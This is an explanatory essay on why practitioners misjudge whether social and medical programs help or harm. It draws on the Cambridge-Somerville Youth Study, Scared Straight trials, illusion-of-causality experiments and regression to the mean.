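# Why practitioner experience fails to reveal that a program causes harm

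## What practitioners see, and what it means for a program to do harm

Practitioners are the people who deliver programs meant to help others, such as social workers, teachers, therapists, doctors and youth workers. After enough cases, most form an opinion about whether their program helps. Researchers can also judge the program by comparing people who took part with similar people who did not. The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict, even over whether the program helps or harms. A practitioner may remember clients who improved, while the comparison indicates that those clients would have done better without the program. Doctors call harm caused by treatment *iatrogenic*, and criminologists and psychologists now use the word too.

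A careful, honest practitioner can work in a program for years without learning that it does harm, because daily work supplies only a particular kind of evidence. The classic case is a delinquency program that began in Massachusetts in the 1930s. Researchers have followed its participants into their eighties.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught clinical medicine and social ethics at Harvard, began planning the study in 1935. He had read that 80% of the men who left a Massachusetts reformatory went back to crime within 5 to 15 years, and he concluded that help had to come much earlier. He proposed "directed friendship", in which a paid adult counsellor would befriend a boy and support his family before the boy got into serious trouble. Cabot designed the program as an experiment to find out whether it worked. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022),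 in *Cohort Profile*, call it the first randomised experiment in criminology.

Local schools made most of the referrals. The staff chose 650 boys from 1,953 names, all between 5 and 13 years old and from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville. Teachers rated about half of them "difficult" and the rest "average". The staff mixed the two on purpose so that taking part would not label a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists then scored each boy on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness, discipline at home and the father's occupation, and sorted the boys into 325 pairs that were as similar as possible. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The other went into the control group, which did not get the program and served as the comparison.

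Counsellors visited each treated boy about twice a month, for 5.5 years on average. They took the boys on outings, helped with reading and arithmetic, and advised the parents. Joan McCord, the criminologist who directed the study for some three decades, reported in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (1981) that more than half the boys had tutoring, over 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camp. Wartime shortages forced the staff to shrink the program in 1942. Whenever they dropped a treated boy, they also dropped his partner from the control group, which left 253 pairs. The program closed at the end of 1945.

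Edwin Powers, by then the director, and Helen Witmer made the first check in 1948. They used court records for all 325 original pairs and found that 96 treated boys and 92 controls had appeared in court. In 1956, William and Joan McCord checked the 253 pairs and found that 107 treated men and 95 controls had been convicted of serious crimes, although the treated men had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced them.

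By the third follow-up, from 1975 to 1979, the men were in their forties and early fifties. McCord and her team searched court, hospital and death records and traced 98% of the men. She counted a man as having an undesirable outcome if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had a medical diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. This was true of 42% of the treated men and 32% of the controls.

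The results on separate measures were more mixed than this headline finding. The criminologist Denise Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, reexamined McCord's first report on the follow-up and found that the groups were equal on many measures and differed only in subtler ways.

| Measure in middle age | Treated men | Control men |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable outcome (McCord's combined measure) | 42% | 32% |
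| Two or more crimes, among men with any criminal record | 78% | 67% |
| White-collar or professional occupation | 29% | 43% |
| Dead by the first stage of the follow-up | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Treated for alcoholism | 7% | 8% |
| Treated in a mental hospital for another illness | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Equal numbers of treated and untreated men had a conviction of some kind, but every significant difference between the groups favored the untreated men. The treated men who had died did so six years earlier on average, and those in mental hospitals had more serious diagnoses than the untreated men there.

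McCord had also asked the treated men whether the program had helped them. Of the 113 who returned the questionnaire, two thirds said it had, and some said it had kept them out of trouble. The court records did not support that last claim.

The closest thing to a statement of the staff's beliefs comes from the first evaluation. Gottfredson thinks its tone made clear that the people involved expected benefits would probably appear later, as the boys matured. No early result can refute such a belief. McCord (1990), in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*, concluded that neither the people who gave the treatment nor the people who received it were good judges of its effects.

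Gottfredson's own work measured staff opinion directly in another program, PATHE, which ran in schools in Charleston, South Carolina, from 1980 to 1983. PATHE combined changes to whole schools with tutoring and counselling for pupils at risk. In surveys, between 62% and 94% of the teachers, depending on the school, agreed that PATHE had a good effect on discipline, and between 80% and 100% agreed that it had a good effect on achievement. An experiment also tested the tutoring and counselling by randomly choosing which of 1,161 at-risk pupils got the help. The teachers were right about schoolwork, as 77% of the helped pupils moved up a grade in the first year, against 70% of the controls. But in six of the seven schools the helped pupils scored higher than the controls on measures of problem behaviour, and overall they reported more drug use. The teachers were judging the whole program, and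 the school-wide part seems to have reduced delinquency in the high schools, so their view of discipline had some basis. However, their answers gave no sign that the individual help might be making behaviour worse.

McCord's results drew angry telephone calls, and people shouted at her in public, according to Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback*, an article about the letters and clippings in her archive. In *Cures That Harm*, McCord (2003) complained of a wider bias against reporting the adverse effects of well-meaning programs. She wrote that editors rejected such findings because they saw nothing constructive in them. A practitioner who relies on colleagues and journals to correct her impressions may therefore not hear of the trials that would do so.

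### How much of the finding of harm survives

Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane, who set out to reanalyse the results on offending, object that McCord kept a man in the analysis even when she had failed to trace his partner. Pairing protects a comparison only if both members are dropped when one is missing, because uneven losses can otherwise make the two groups differ. The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to the first report, from 1978. Welsh and colleagues report that for the 1981 analysis, which produced the 42% and 32%, McCord dropped the 12 broken pairs and used the remaining 241. The losses were also small, at five treated men and seven controls. Even if all seven missing controls had bad outcomes and none of the five missing treated men did, the gap would narrow by only about three points.

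The cut of 1942 is a more serious worry. The staff's criteria included how well a boy cooperated and how far away his family had moved, and Gottfredson adds that they let go only treated boys with "relatively few needs" and none of the difficult ones. So the treated group lost boys whom the counsellors could see were doing well, while the control group lost those boys' partners, whose progress nobody had checked. This kind of selection can leave the treated group slightly worse off than the controls even if the program does no harm. Powers and Witmer compared the remaining groups on 20 characteristics and found no significant differences, but Gottfredson noticed that the small differences favoured the controls on 19 of the 20. Because the characteristics overlap, this is weaker evidence than 20 independent comparisons would give, but it is still some evidence that the treated group was worse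 off.

The coin tosses were also less thorough than the usual account implies. According to Gottfredson's reconstruction, the staff tossed separately for only 12 pairs. They grouped most of the others into about 45 sets, split the pairs in each set between two columns, and tossed once per set to decide which column got counsellors. That makes fewer than 60 tosses rather than 325, so any habit in how the staff filled the columns could have affected the comparison more. Another eight boys got counsellors without a toss, and brothers always went into the same group.

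McCord also tested many outcomes. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance would produce one that large less than five times in a hundred, so anyone who tests dozens of outcomes should expect one or two false alarms. But chance should produce differences in both directions, and here the significant ones all went against the treated boys. There is also a plausible mechanism. McCord and two colleagues reported in 1999 that treated boys who went to summer camp more than once did worse than their partners by a ratio of ten to one, while a single visit made no difference. They suspected "deviancy training", in which boys with little supervision reward one another for boasting about rule-breaking. However, counsellors chose which boys went to camp and may have chosen those already in difficulty.

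The latest evidence concerns deaths. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, traced the participants 72 years after the program ended and compared 235 complete pairs. They found that 220 of the treated men and 210 of the controls had died, a ratio of 1.05 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.11. The result is not significant because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. They also found no significant difference in early deaths, causes of death or age at death, and concluded that the earlier harm to mortality had not persisted.

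That follow-up is weaker evidence against harm than it first appears. Nine in ten men had died in both groups, so the ratio of deaths could not be far above 1. Even if every treated man had died, it would have been only 1.12. The timing of deaths is more informative. Welsh and colleagues estimated the treated men's death rate over the whole period at 1.18 times that of the controls, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.41, which suggests harm but just misses significance. For deaths before 40 the ratio was 1.15, but only 32 men across both groups died that young, and the interval of 0.55 to 2.43 includes almost any moderate effect, good or bad. The 2019 follow-up did not cover crime, alcohol or mental illness.

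So the claim that the program shortened lives now looks doubtful. The broader claim, that it left men somewhat worse off in middle age, is perhaps more likely than not true, but it rests on one follow-up that may plausibly have been biased. David Farrington and David Hawkins, commenting on the 2019 results, suggested that the original effects had been rather weak, which seems fair. The evidence that the program brought no benefit is much stronger. Northeastern University, which now houses the study, states that in middle age the treated men had not done better on any outcome. So even if the true effect was zero, most of the men who answered McCord were mistaken in crediting the program, at least on the matters she could check.

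### Harm, deterioration and the counterfactual

A program causes *harm* when a person's outcome is worse than the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same person without the program. *Deterioration* means that a person is worse off than when they started, whatever the cause. People easily confuse the two because they can see deterioration but generally cannot see harm, which depends on a comparison with something that did not happen.

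A boy can improve during a program that harms him, or get worse during one that helps him. A boy who commits ten offences in the year before he gets a counsellor and six in the year after has improved. But if he would have committed three without the counsellor, perhaps because he was growing up or had a new job, the program harmed him. A ten-year-old with two offences who commits five a year at fifteen has visibly got worse. But if he would have committed nine without the program, it helped him a great deal. The second case is plausible in a study like Cabot's, whose participants had a median age of ten and a half and were about to enter the years when boys commonly get into more trouble.

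In symbols, let B be a person's state at the start, Y₁ the later state with the program and Y₀ the later state without it, with higher numbers better. A practitioner watches the change from start to finish, Y₁ − B. That change has two parts:

Y₁ − B = (Y₀ − B) + (Y₁ − Y₀)

The change a practitioner sees in a client is the sum of what would have happened anyway and the effect of the program. A program does harm when its effect is negative. If clients would gain ten points without the program and the program reduces that gain by four, the practitioner sees each client gain six. However carefully she records those gains, she cannot use them to separate the program's effect from what would have happened anyway.

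Sometimes it is obvious what an intervention caused. Berleman (1980), in *Juvenile Delinquency Prevention Experiments*, a review for the US Department of Justice, remarks that nobody needs a control group to learn that a lit match hurts a bare foot. Everyone knows that a foot left alone does not suddenly burn. Delinquency is different, because children get better and worse for reasons that no one fully understands. Berleman grants that the impressions of staff and clients are useful for suggesting ideas. But people who have worked hard want to see results, and even a clear-eyed observer cannot tell from the treated children alone whether they would have fared differently without the service. In nine of the ten delinquency experiments he found that had addressed the question with a comparison group, the program did no better than no program.

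A *randomised trial* can show whether a program harms a group of people. Researchers assign people by chance to the program or to a control group, so the groups differ only by luck and by the program, and the effect of luck shrinks as the groups grow. The control group supplies a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs among comparable people who do not get the treatment. In McCord's 1981 analysis, 42% of treated men had undesirable outcomes, and comparing this with the base rate of 32% revealed the harm. Trials of Scared Straight, a program of prison visits meant to frighten teenagers out of crime, revealed harm in the same way.

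A trial does not show which people a program harmed, or how many. Taking McCord's figures at face value, 42 of every hundred treated men had bad outcomes, and about 32 would have had them without the program, a net increase of ten. Those ten look exactly like the other 32. The number harmed may also be more than ten, because a program can rescue some people while damaging others. It could be anywhere from ten in every hundred, if the program rescued nobody, to 42, if it rescued all 32 who would otherwise have had bad outcomes.

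A counsellor is in a worse position. Of every hundred boys he befriended, 58 avoided all the outcomes on McCord's list, and unless he knows the base rate, he has no reason to suspect that 68 would have done so without the program. His *caseload*, the people he treats over a given time, might be thirty boys, so the difference comes to three of them, and it showed up when they were middle-aged.

### Why useless or harmful help can look effective

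*Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* (Lilienfeld, Ritschel, Lynn and colleagues, 2014) lists 26 reasons a useless or even harmful therapy can seem to succeed, and sorts them into three classes.

Practitioners may see improvement that a therapy's specific methods did not cause, for three kinds of reasons. First, somebody may perceive a change when the client has not changed. Clients may remember their starting point as worse than it was, or tell the therapist what they think she hopes to hear. Second, clients may really change, but for reasons outside the therapy. They may recover naturally, grow up, find a partner or start a second treatment at the same time. Their scores may also regress to the mean, because people selected for a service at an extreme moment tend to score closer to the average when measured again. Third, clients may really change because they are in treatment,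 but through features that almost any treatment shares, such as hope, novelty, or the wish to justify the effort already spent.

That last class concerns a different comparison, because Lilienfeld and colleagues want to know whether a therapy's own techniques do anything. If the hope that comes with treatment leaves a client better off than she would have been untreated, the program has benefited her by the definition above, whatever its techniques contributed. But this benefit can hide damage from a technique. The therapist sees the client improve and credits the technique, when the client would have done better with the hope alone.

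Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that the same errors can also make a harmless therapy look harmful. A client who starts therapy a month before a divorce may well get worse, and the therapy will probably be blamed. Cambridge-Somerville may contain another example. Uneven loss of clients usually makes a program look better than it is, because the people who are doing badly tend to leave. But in 1942 the staff released the boys who were doing well, which would have made a program with no effect look damaging. A practitioner therefore can't just discount her impressions by a fixed amount, because she has to know which errors are at work and in which direction each one biases her.

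Some errors enter a practitioner's evidence when people arrive. Many services meet people just after something has gone wrong, when they will probably improve with or without help, though Cabot's staff took average boys as well as difficult ones. Other errors enter when people leave, because practitioners usually don't learn their outcomes. Practitioners also notice only part of what happens to the people who stay. A counsellor who called twice a month did not hear what boys told one another at camp or know how healthy they were at 45, and therapists often miss decline in clients they see every week.

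Practitioners are also limited in what they can compare. Cabot required excellent records, and his counsellors wrote up each encounter with a boy or his family, down to verbatim conversations, but they kept no such records on the control boys. A counsellor could therefore compare a boy only with his earlier self or with other boys who had counsellors. She also had to explain the changes she saw. When a boy settled down, her friendship with him was the most obvious explanation; when the police arrested him, she could blame his father, his street or his friends. A counsellor who always reasoned this way could go on treating boys for decades and see each new case as confirming what she already believed.

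## The missing comparison with people who were not treated

To find out whether a program changes an outcome, a counsellor has to know how often the outcome occurs with the program and how often it occurs without it. Comparing a boy with his earlier self, or with the other boys she counsels, tells her only the first of these. Psychologists who study judgments of cause and effect lay this out as a table with four cells, each labelled with a letter that stands for a number of people.

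| | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | a | b |
| Not treated | c | d |

The *contingency*, or ΔP ("delta P"), is the rate of improvement among the treated minus the rate among the untreated:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

If treated and untreated people are otherwise comparable, a higher recovery rate among the treated suggests that the treatment helps, and a lower one suggests that it does harm. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a pill that 100 patients take and another 100 do not. Eighty recover in each group, so the pill does nothing. But a doctor who met only the patients who took it would see 80 of the 100 get well.

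A practitioner is usually in that doctor's position. She treats the people who come to her, so all her cases go into the top row. Suppose 100 clients go through a program and 60 improve, but 70 of the 100 would have improved without it.

| | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 clients, with the program | 60 | 40 |
| The same 100, had there been no program | 70 | 30 |

The contingency is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, so the program does harm. The practitioner knows only that 60% of her clients improved, so she can tell only that the contingency lies between −0.40, if everyone would have improved anyway, and +0.60, if nobody would have. Treating a thousand clients would make her estimate of the 60% more precise, but it wouldn't narrow that range, because she would still not know that 70% improve without the program.

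She also has 60 successes to remember. In the simplest case, the program helps nobody, so all 60 would have improved without it. Of the 40 who did not improve, 30 would not have improved either way, and the program prevented the other ten from improving. Nobody can tell which ten these are, and all 40 look like hard cases to the practitioner.

### How people judge invented medicines

Seeing some untreated people may not be enough to correct a practitioner's judgment. Psychologists have tested how well people judge a treatment when they can see all four combinations of treatment and outcome, and Matute and colleagues review two decades of such experiments by their own group. In the standard version, a volunteer imagines being a doctor and looks at the records of invented patients one at a time, usually 40 or 50 in all. Each record shows whether the patient took an invented drug and then whether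 the patient recovered. At the end, the volunteer rates the drug from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective). The experimenters make recovery equally likely with and without the drug, so the right answer is 0.

Volunteers often give a much higher rating, an error that the researchers call an *illusion of causality*. The illusion is stronger when recovery is common. Volunteers who see 75% of patients recover, treated or not, believe more strongly that the drug works than those who see 25% recover. It is also stronger when 75% of patients get the drug than when 25% do, especially if recovery is common too. Both conditions increase the number of people in cell a, who took the drug and got better and so make it look effective. Many services meet both conditions, because most of their clients would improve anyway and the staff treat all of them.

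In another version of the experiment, the volunteers choose whom to treat. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment Facilitates the Development of a Belief in Its Effectiveness*, found that people who knew the drug had side effects gave it less often and overestimated its effectiveness less. Practitioners will therefore tend to give nearly everyone a treatment that seems harmless, such as friendly advice, and treating nearly everyone makes it look effective.

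Medical training does not seem to protect people from the illusion. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited working physicians online and showed each of them 60 invented patients with an invented disease. The doctors decided patient by patient whether to give an untested drug. A label, supposedly from an AI system, marked half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, since the drug's effect did not differ between the two groups. For 105 doctors, the drug raised their patients' recovery rate from 20% to 70%. For another 118, it had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

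| | Drug that works | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rating (0–100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |

The doctors rated the useless drug almost as highly as the drug that worked. In both experiments, 70% of the treated patients recovered. The experiments differed only in the recovery rate of the untreated patients, which was 20% for the drug that worked and 70% for the useless one. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70% both times, as one would expect if the doctors judged the drug by the patients they had treated and ignored the rest. The label probably contributed too, because it led the doctors to expect success.

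The doctors with the useless drug did have untreated patients to look at, since they withheld it from about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients on average. Most of those untreated patients recovered, yet the doctors still rated the drug at 47 for the less sensitive group. Doctors who gave it to more patients also tended to rate it higher. Vinas and colleagues warn that the task was artificial, and that doctors who know nothing about a disease may reasonably defer to a classification system. That could excuse their choice of whom to treat, but it is a weaker excuse for their ratings, since they had just watched the untreated patients recover.

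The size of the illusion depends partly on how researchers measure it. When the right answer is zero, any error on the usual scale from 0 to 100 raises the rating. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, showed 119 volunteers a machine with a light that had no connection with the electric shocks the machine gave. Those who used the usual scale rated the light's power to cause shocks at 57 on average. Others used a scale that ran from "definitely prevents" to "definitely causes", with zero in the middle, and gave an average of 39. The usual scale therefore exaggerates the illusion, perhaps by a good deal, but the illusion appears on both scales.

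More experience does not remove the illusion either, as the title of Barberia and colleagues (2019), *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, indicates. Volunteers may also assume that the treated patients were sicker, in which case equal recovery rates would be evidence for the drug. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated conditions does not diminish causal illusions* (2025) tested this by telling some volunteers that chance had decided who got the drug, and their illusions were no weaker.

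None of these experiments involved a harmful treatment. People generally judge harmful treatments more accurately, if they can see outcomes both with and without the treatment. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports that when an outcome is less common after a cause than without it, people reliably judge that the cause prevents the outcome. But volunteers in medicine experiments can rarely give that answer, because the usual rating scale has no values below zero. Ng and colleagues report that other researchers defended this scale on the ground that the idea of a medicine making patients worse might confuse volunteers. Ng and colleagues disagree, since it isn't hard to imagine an experimental drug that prevents recovery.

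A volunteer who can spot a strongly harmful drug may not notice a contingency of −0.10. In these experiments, a 60% success rate biases judgments upwards enough to make a drug with no effect look fairly good. A practitioner is subject to the same bias, and she has no untreated cases to compare with her treated ones.

### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison began a program meant to deter teenagers from crime by frightening them. Groups of young people who were in trouble, or seemed to be heading for it, visited the prison, where the inmates gave an aggressive talk about life inside, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The program was very cheap. A similar one in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant.

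Arnold Shapiro's 1979 television documentary made the program famous. It reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit, a success rate of 94%. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the program. In a 1999 follow-up film, 10 of 12 youths were free of offences after three months. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) points out that neither film gave figures for young people who had not made the visit. In the table, the 1999 film's figures are a = 10 and b = 2.

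James Finckenauer, a criminologist, made the missing comparison for the original New Jersey program. He assigned 82 young people to the prison visit or to a control group and checked their court records for six months. Of those who visited the prison, 41% committed new offences, compared with 11% of the controls. So 89% of the controls committed no new offences over six months, twice the length of the films' follow-up. The films followed different youths, and some in Finckenauer's study were not delinquents, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the films' success rates of 83% and 94% over three months are not evidence that the program worked if similar young people may do as well without it.

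Finckenauer's study had a serious flaw, because only eight of the eleven agencies that referred young people to it followed the random assignment correctly. If the other three sent their most worrying cases to the prison, the visitors would have done worse whatever happened there. Finckenauer reanalysed the results to allow for this and still found harm.

Petrosino and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of this kind of program and found nine, from eight American states, published between 1967 and 1992. One assigned cases alternately instead of randomly. Seven reported results that the reviewers could combine. The last column of the table below gives the *odds ratio*, which is the odds of offending after a visit divided by the odds without one, so a figure above 1 means more offending among the visitors.

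| Trial | Offended after the visit | Offended without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11 to 12.67) |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61 to 3.77) |
| Michigan (JOLT), 1979 | 0.69 offences each | 0.47 offences each | 1.05 (0.54 to 2.07) |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44 to 2.66) |
| Texas, 1981 | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57 to 3.83) |
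| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65 to 18.02) |
| California (SQUIRES), 1983 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86 to 5.09) |

Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, a summary of the same review, reports 946 participants in the nine trials, almost all boys. The visits multiplied the odds of offending by between 1.6 and 1.7. If 30 of every 100 youths would have offended without the visit, about 42 would offend after it. The people who run the program would then see 58 of every 100 stay out of trouble, when 70 would have done so without the program. These figures are nearly the same as in the example of the 100 clients.

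The trials are individually weak. Most were small, and only two of the seven found a statistically significant difference. Seven of the nine did not explain how they had randomised. The evaluation of JOLT, a Michigan program, dropped the youths who failed to turn up, so nobody knows whether the remaining groups were still alike. In Virginia the visitors did slightly better than the controls at nine and twelve months, but the study had lost 42% of its participants by nine months and 55% by twelve. In Texas all three treated groups reported less delinquency than the controls, though the court records pointed the other way. The reviewers combined only the earliest result from each trial. Two of the reviewers disclose that they had already published an article reporting harm.

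The combined result holds up fairly well under these criticisms. With Finckenauer's study left out, the odds ratio falls from 1.72 to 1.47, and the interval of 1.03 to 2.11 still excludes 1. With JOLT left out as well, it was 1.68. All seven trials had results in the direction of harm, which would happen only about once in 128 times if the visits made no difference and each trial were equally likely to go either way. Selective publication is an unlikely explanation, because the reviewers looked for unpublished reports and several of the trials came from government documents and dissertations. The reviewers could not combine two other trials. The one in Mississippi also had results slightly in the direction of harm on court records, and the one in Kansas found no difference on any measure of crime. The evidence that these programs fail to prevent crime is strong, and the evidence that they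 caused some is good, although the size of the increase is uncertain.

In two of those trials, staff would have seen the young people improve. In Kansas they behaved better after the program than before it, and in Mississippi they improved between the first year and the second. The control groups in both places also improved.

Shapiro returned to the subject in 2011 with a television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*. In Youth Today's *New 'Scared Straight' Series Backs Discredited Strategy* (2011), he said he had never read the research and preferred his own common sense. He had kept in touch with the 17 youths from the first film and counted 14 of them as "good" some twenty years later. His main argument was that judges and probation officers would be fools to keep sending children to the prisons if they saw no results. He repeated it to the television critic Andy Dehnart and added, "I believe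 what I'm seeing." *Beyond Scared Straight's Real-Life Controversy* (Dehnart, 2011) also quotes him as saying that his shows were the only accurate studies of modern programs.

The judges were probably not foolish, since they saw many of the young people they sent do well. But judges, teachers and police officers see the same two cells of the table as Shapiro did. If a hundred of them agree, the figure for the top row becomes more reliable, but there is still no figure for the bottom row.

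In the Illinois trial, surveys of the participants, their parents and their teachers showed unanimous support for the program. The evaluators, who also had the control group's police contacts, advised against continuing it. SQUIRES, which began at San Quentin prison in California in 1964, may be the oldest program of the kind. Its participants scored better than the controls on all eight measures of attitude, so anyone who talked to them afterwards would have had reason to be pleased. Within a year, though, 81% of them had been arrested, against 67% of the controls. According to Petrosino and colleagues, the evaluation was ended and the program was kept. Nearly thirty years later, Youth Today spoke to Dan Macallair, a juvenile justice advocate in San Francisco, who groaned at the news of Shapiro's series but thought SQUIRES was helpful because of his conversations with local young people.

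Shapiro also had a better argument. The trials were old, and he said that the new programs included counselling, which the old ones had lacked. A trial from 1983 can't settle what a different program did in 2011. However, the Texas researchers had tested a prison visit followed by counselling, and 39% of that group offended, compared with 28% of the controls, a difference that was not significant. Petrosino told Dehnart that the new programs had to show that they were not harming anyone. Nobody had reported a randomised trial since 1992, and according to the review another was unlikely because government agencies would find it hard to justify paying to evaluate a program that most researchers already considered useless or harmful. The OJJDP's *Justice Department Discourages the Use of "Scared Straight" Programs* confirms that the US Justice Department had stopped supporting such programs.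 Enthusiasts could therefore still say, correctly, that no one had tested the current version.

### The comparison in the practitioner's head

An experienced practitioner may have some information about the bottom row. She may remember clients from before the program existed, know what became of people who turned it down, and have a general idea of how such people usually fare. Sometimes this is enough. If 95% of patients with some infection die without treatment, and a doctor's first five patients on a new drug all survive, she can be confident that something changed, because five survivals in a row would otherwise happen about three times in ten million. But if 70% recover without treatment, five recoveries in a row happen by luck about one time in six.

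Knowing the untreated success rate accurately would also help a practitioner notice subtler effects. If the practitioner with 100 clients had counted her 60 successes and knew for certain that the untreated rate was 70%, she would have good reason to worry, because a program that did nothing would produce 60 or fewer successes only about one time in fifty. If she guessed 65%, she could still see that something might be wrong, but if she guessed 55%, she would mistake the harm for a benefit.

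People's guesses can be much further out than that. Ng and colleagues tested volunteers who had seen shocks follow 75% of the time whether the light was on or off. Afterwards, the volunteers estimated the rate at about 72% with the light on and about 45% with it off. This may be partly because they had seen only eight trials without the light, against 24 with it. Underestimating by about 30 points would lead the practitioner to think that 40 of her clients would have improved without her. She would then credit the program with 20 successes, when it had actually kept ten clients from improving.

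People do better when they see the untreated cases in a separate block. In *When Success Is Not Enough* (Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute, 2020), 99 volunteers each saw the daily diary of one imaginary patient with headaches, covering 20 days before a drug and 20 days on it. Headaches fell from 70% of days to 40% in some diaries, and from 40% to 10% in others. The volunteers estimated both rates, and the difference between them, quite accurately. But those who saw the patient with fewer headaches thought the drug worked better, although it had removed the same number of headache days. That opinion is defensible, since a fall from 40% to 10% is larger in proportion. The volunteers in Ng and colleagues' second experiment also estimated both rates correctly, but they found them equal and still rated the light as a cause of the shocks.

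For the imaginary patient, only the drug changed between the two periods. Real clients often arrive at their worst and would improve anyway, so their state beforehand is a poor guide to what belongs in the untreated row. A comparison with earlier clients avoids that problem if the service took in the same kinds of people then, followed them for as long, and counted success in the same way, and if nothing else has changed since. If arrests of teenagers are falling across a whole city, for example, any program that started last year will look better than what came before it. Clients who refused the program are a less useful comparison, because people's reasons for refusing often affect how they turn out.

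General knowledge of how such people usually fare is perhaps the most tempting substitute for an untreated comparison group, but the prison-visit trials suggest that it can mislead. The share of untreated youths who offended was 11% over six months in New Jersey and 67% over twelve months in California, although both groups were American teenagers judged to be in trouble or at risk of it. A New Jersey youth worker who reasonably believed that most delinquents soon offend again would have seen 59% of the prison visitors stay out of trouble and thought the program a great success, even though 89% of the untreated youths stayed out of trouble.

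## Regression to the mean and natural recovery

A practitioner who compares clients with how they were on their first day is usually comparing them with a time when they were doing worse than usual. For example, a man might find a therapist after the worst month of his year, or a school might refer a girl to a counsellor in the week she hits somebody. Hartman (2009), in *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful*, notes that patients typically seek care when their symptoms are worse than average.

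People who score very high on a distress questionnaire will probably score lower the next time, because a score has a lasting part and a passing part. A client's answers depend on how troubled she generally is, but also on whether she slept badly or has just quarrelled with her sister. Among people with very high scores, the passing part has usually pushed the score up. By the next measurement many of those troubles have passed, and only some of the group will have new ones, so the group's average falls back towards the average of the population it came from. According to OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean*, the fall is larger when chance plays a larger part in the score.

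### How far scores fall without help

Suppose that a whole population fills in the same questionnaire twice, a few months apart, and that the average and the spread of the scores stay the same. The *correlation* between the two sets of scores, r, is 1 if everybody keeps exactly the same place and 0 if the first score is no guide to the second. The usual measure of spread is the *standard deviation* (SD), and a person's *standardised score*, z, is the number of SDs by which she is above the average. The best prediction of her second standardised score is r × z. If r is 0.6, people who were two SDs above the average the first time will be about 1.2 SDs above it the second time. Each person's expected fall is therefore (1 − r) × z SDs, and for a group that a service has chosen for its high scores:

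expected fall = SD × (1 − r) × average z of the people chosen

Suppose a service accepts anyone who scores above 65 on a distress questionnaire with an average of 50, an SD of 10 and a correlation of 0.6 between first and second scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of people qualify, and they score 69.4 on average, or 1.94 SDs above the population's average. Without any help, we would expect their average to fall by 10 × 0.4 × 1.94, or about 7.8 points, to about 61.6 the second time.

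Suppose the service does harm and adds 4 points to each client's distress. The second average is then 65.6, when it would have been 61.6 without the service. The practitioner doesn't know the lower figure, so she sees distress fall from 69.4 to 65.6, an improvement of nearly 4 points. About 68 of every hundred clients score better than they did on arrival, compared with about 83 without the service.

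How well this hides the harm depends on how stable the problem is over time. The table varies only the correlation.

| Correlation between the two scores | Second average without the program | Second average with the harmful program | Change the practitioner sees, from 69.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 57.8 | 61.8 | 7.6 points better |
| 0.6 | 61.6 | 65.6 | 3.8 points better |
| 0.8 | 65.5 | 69.5 | almost none |
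| 0.9 | 67.4 | 71.4 | 2.1 points worse |

A program that leaves clients 4 points worse off than no treatment would can still look successful if their distress varies a lot from month to month, whereas the harm would show up as deterioration if their distress hardly varied. A higher cut-off for entry can also hide more harm. If the service accepted only people who scored above 70, they would improve by about 9.5 points without treatment, so staff who see the most severe cases could do the most damage before their average client looked any worse.

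A practitioner could allow for this if she expected clients to improve by themselves. But Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found that people mostly don't expect regression to the mean, even when they have studied statistics. They told graduate students in psychology that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that such a score is the person's true IQ plus a random error. They then asked for a range that would almost certainly contain the true IQ. Since 140 is far above average, the error had more likely raised the score than lowered it, so the range should have extended further below 140 than above. Only 24 of the 108 students gave a range like that, and most centered theirs on 140.

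People with long experience can still fail to allow for regression to the mean. Officers on an Israeli army selection board predicted the final grades of more than 200 candidates for officer school. They knew from research that their predictions correlated with the real grades at only about 0.2 to 0.4. With correlations that low, sound predictions would have stayed close to the average, with at most two-fifths of the spread of the real grades. The officers' predictions were instead spread almost exactly as widely as the real grades, except that they predicted too few failures. A therapist makes much the same mistake if she assumes that a client who scored 69 would have stayed at 69 without therapy.

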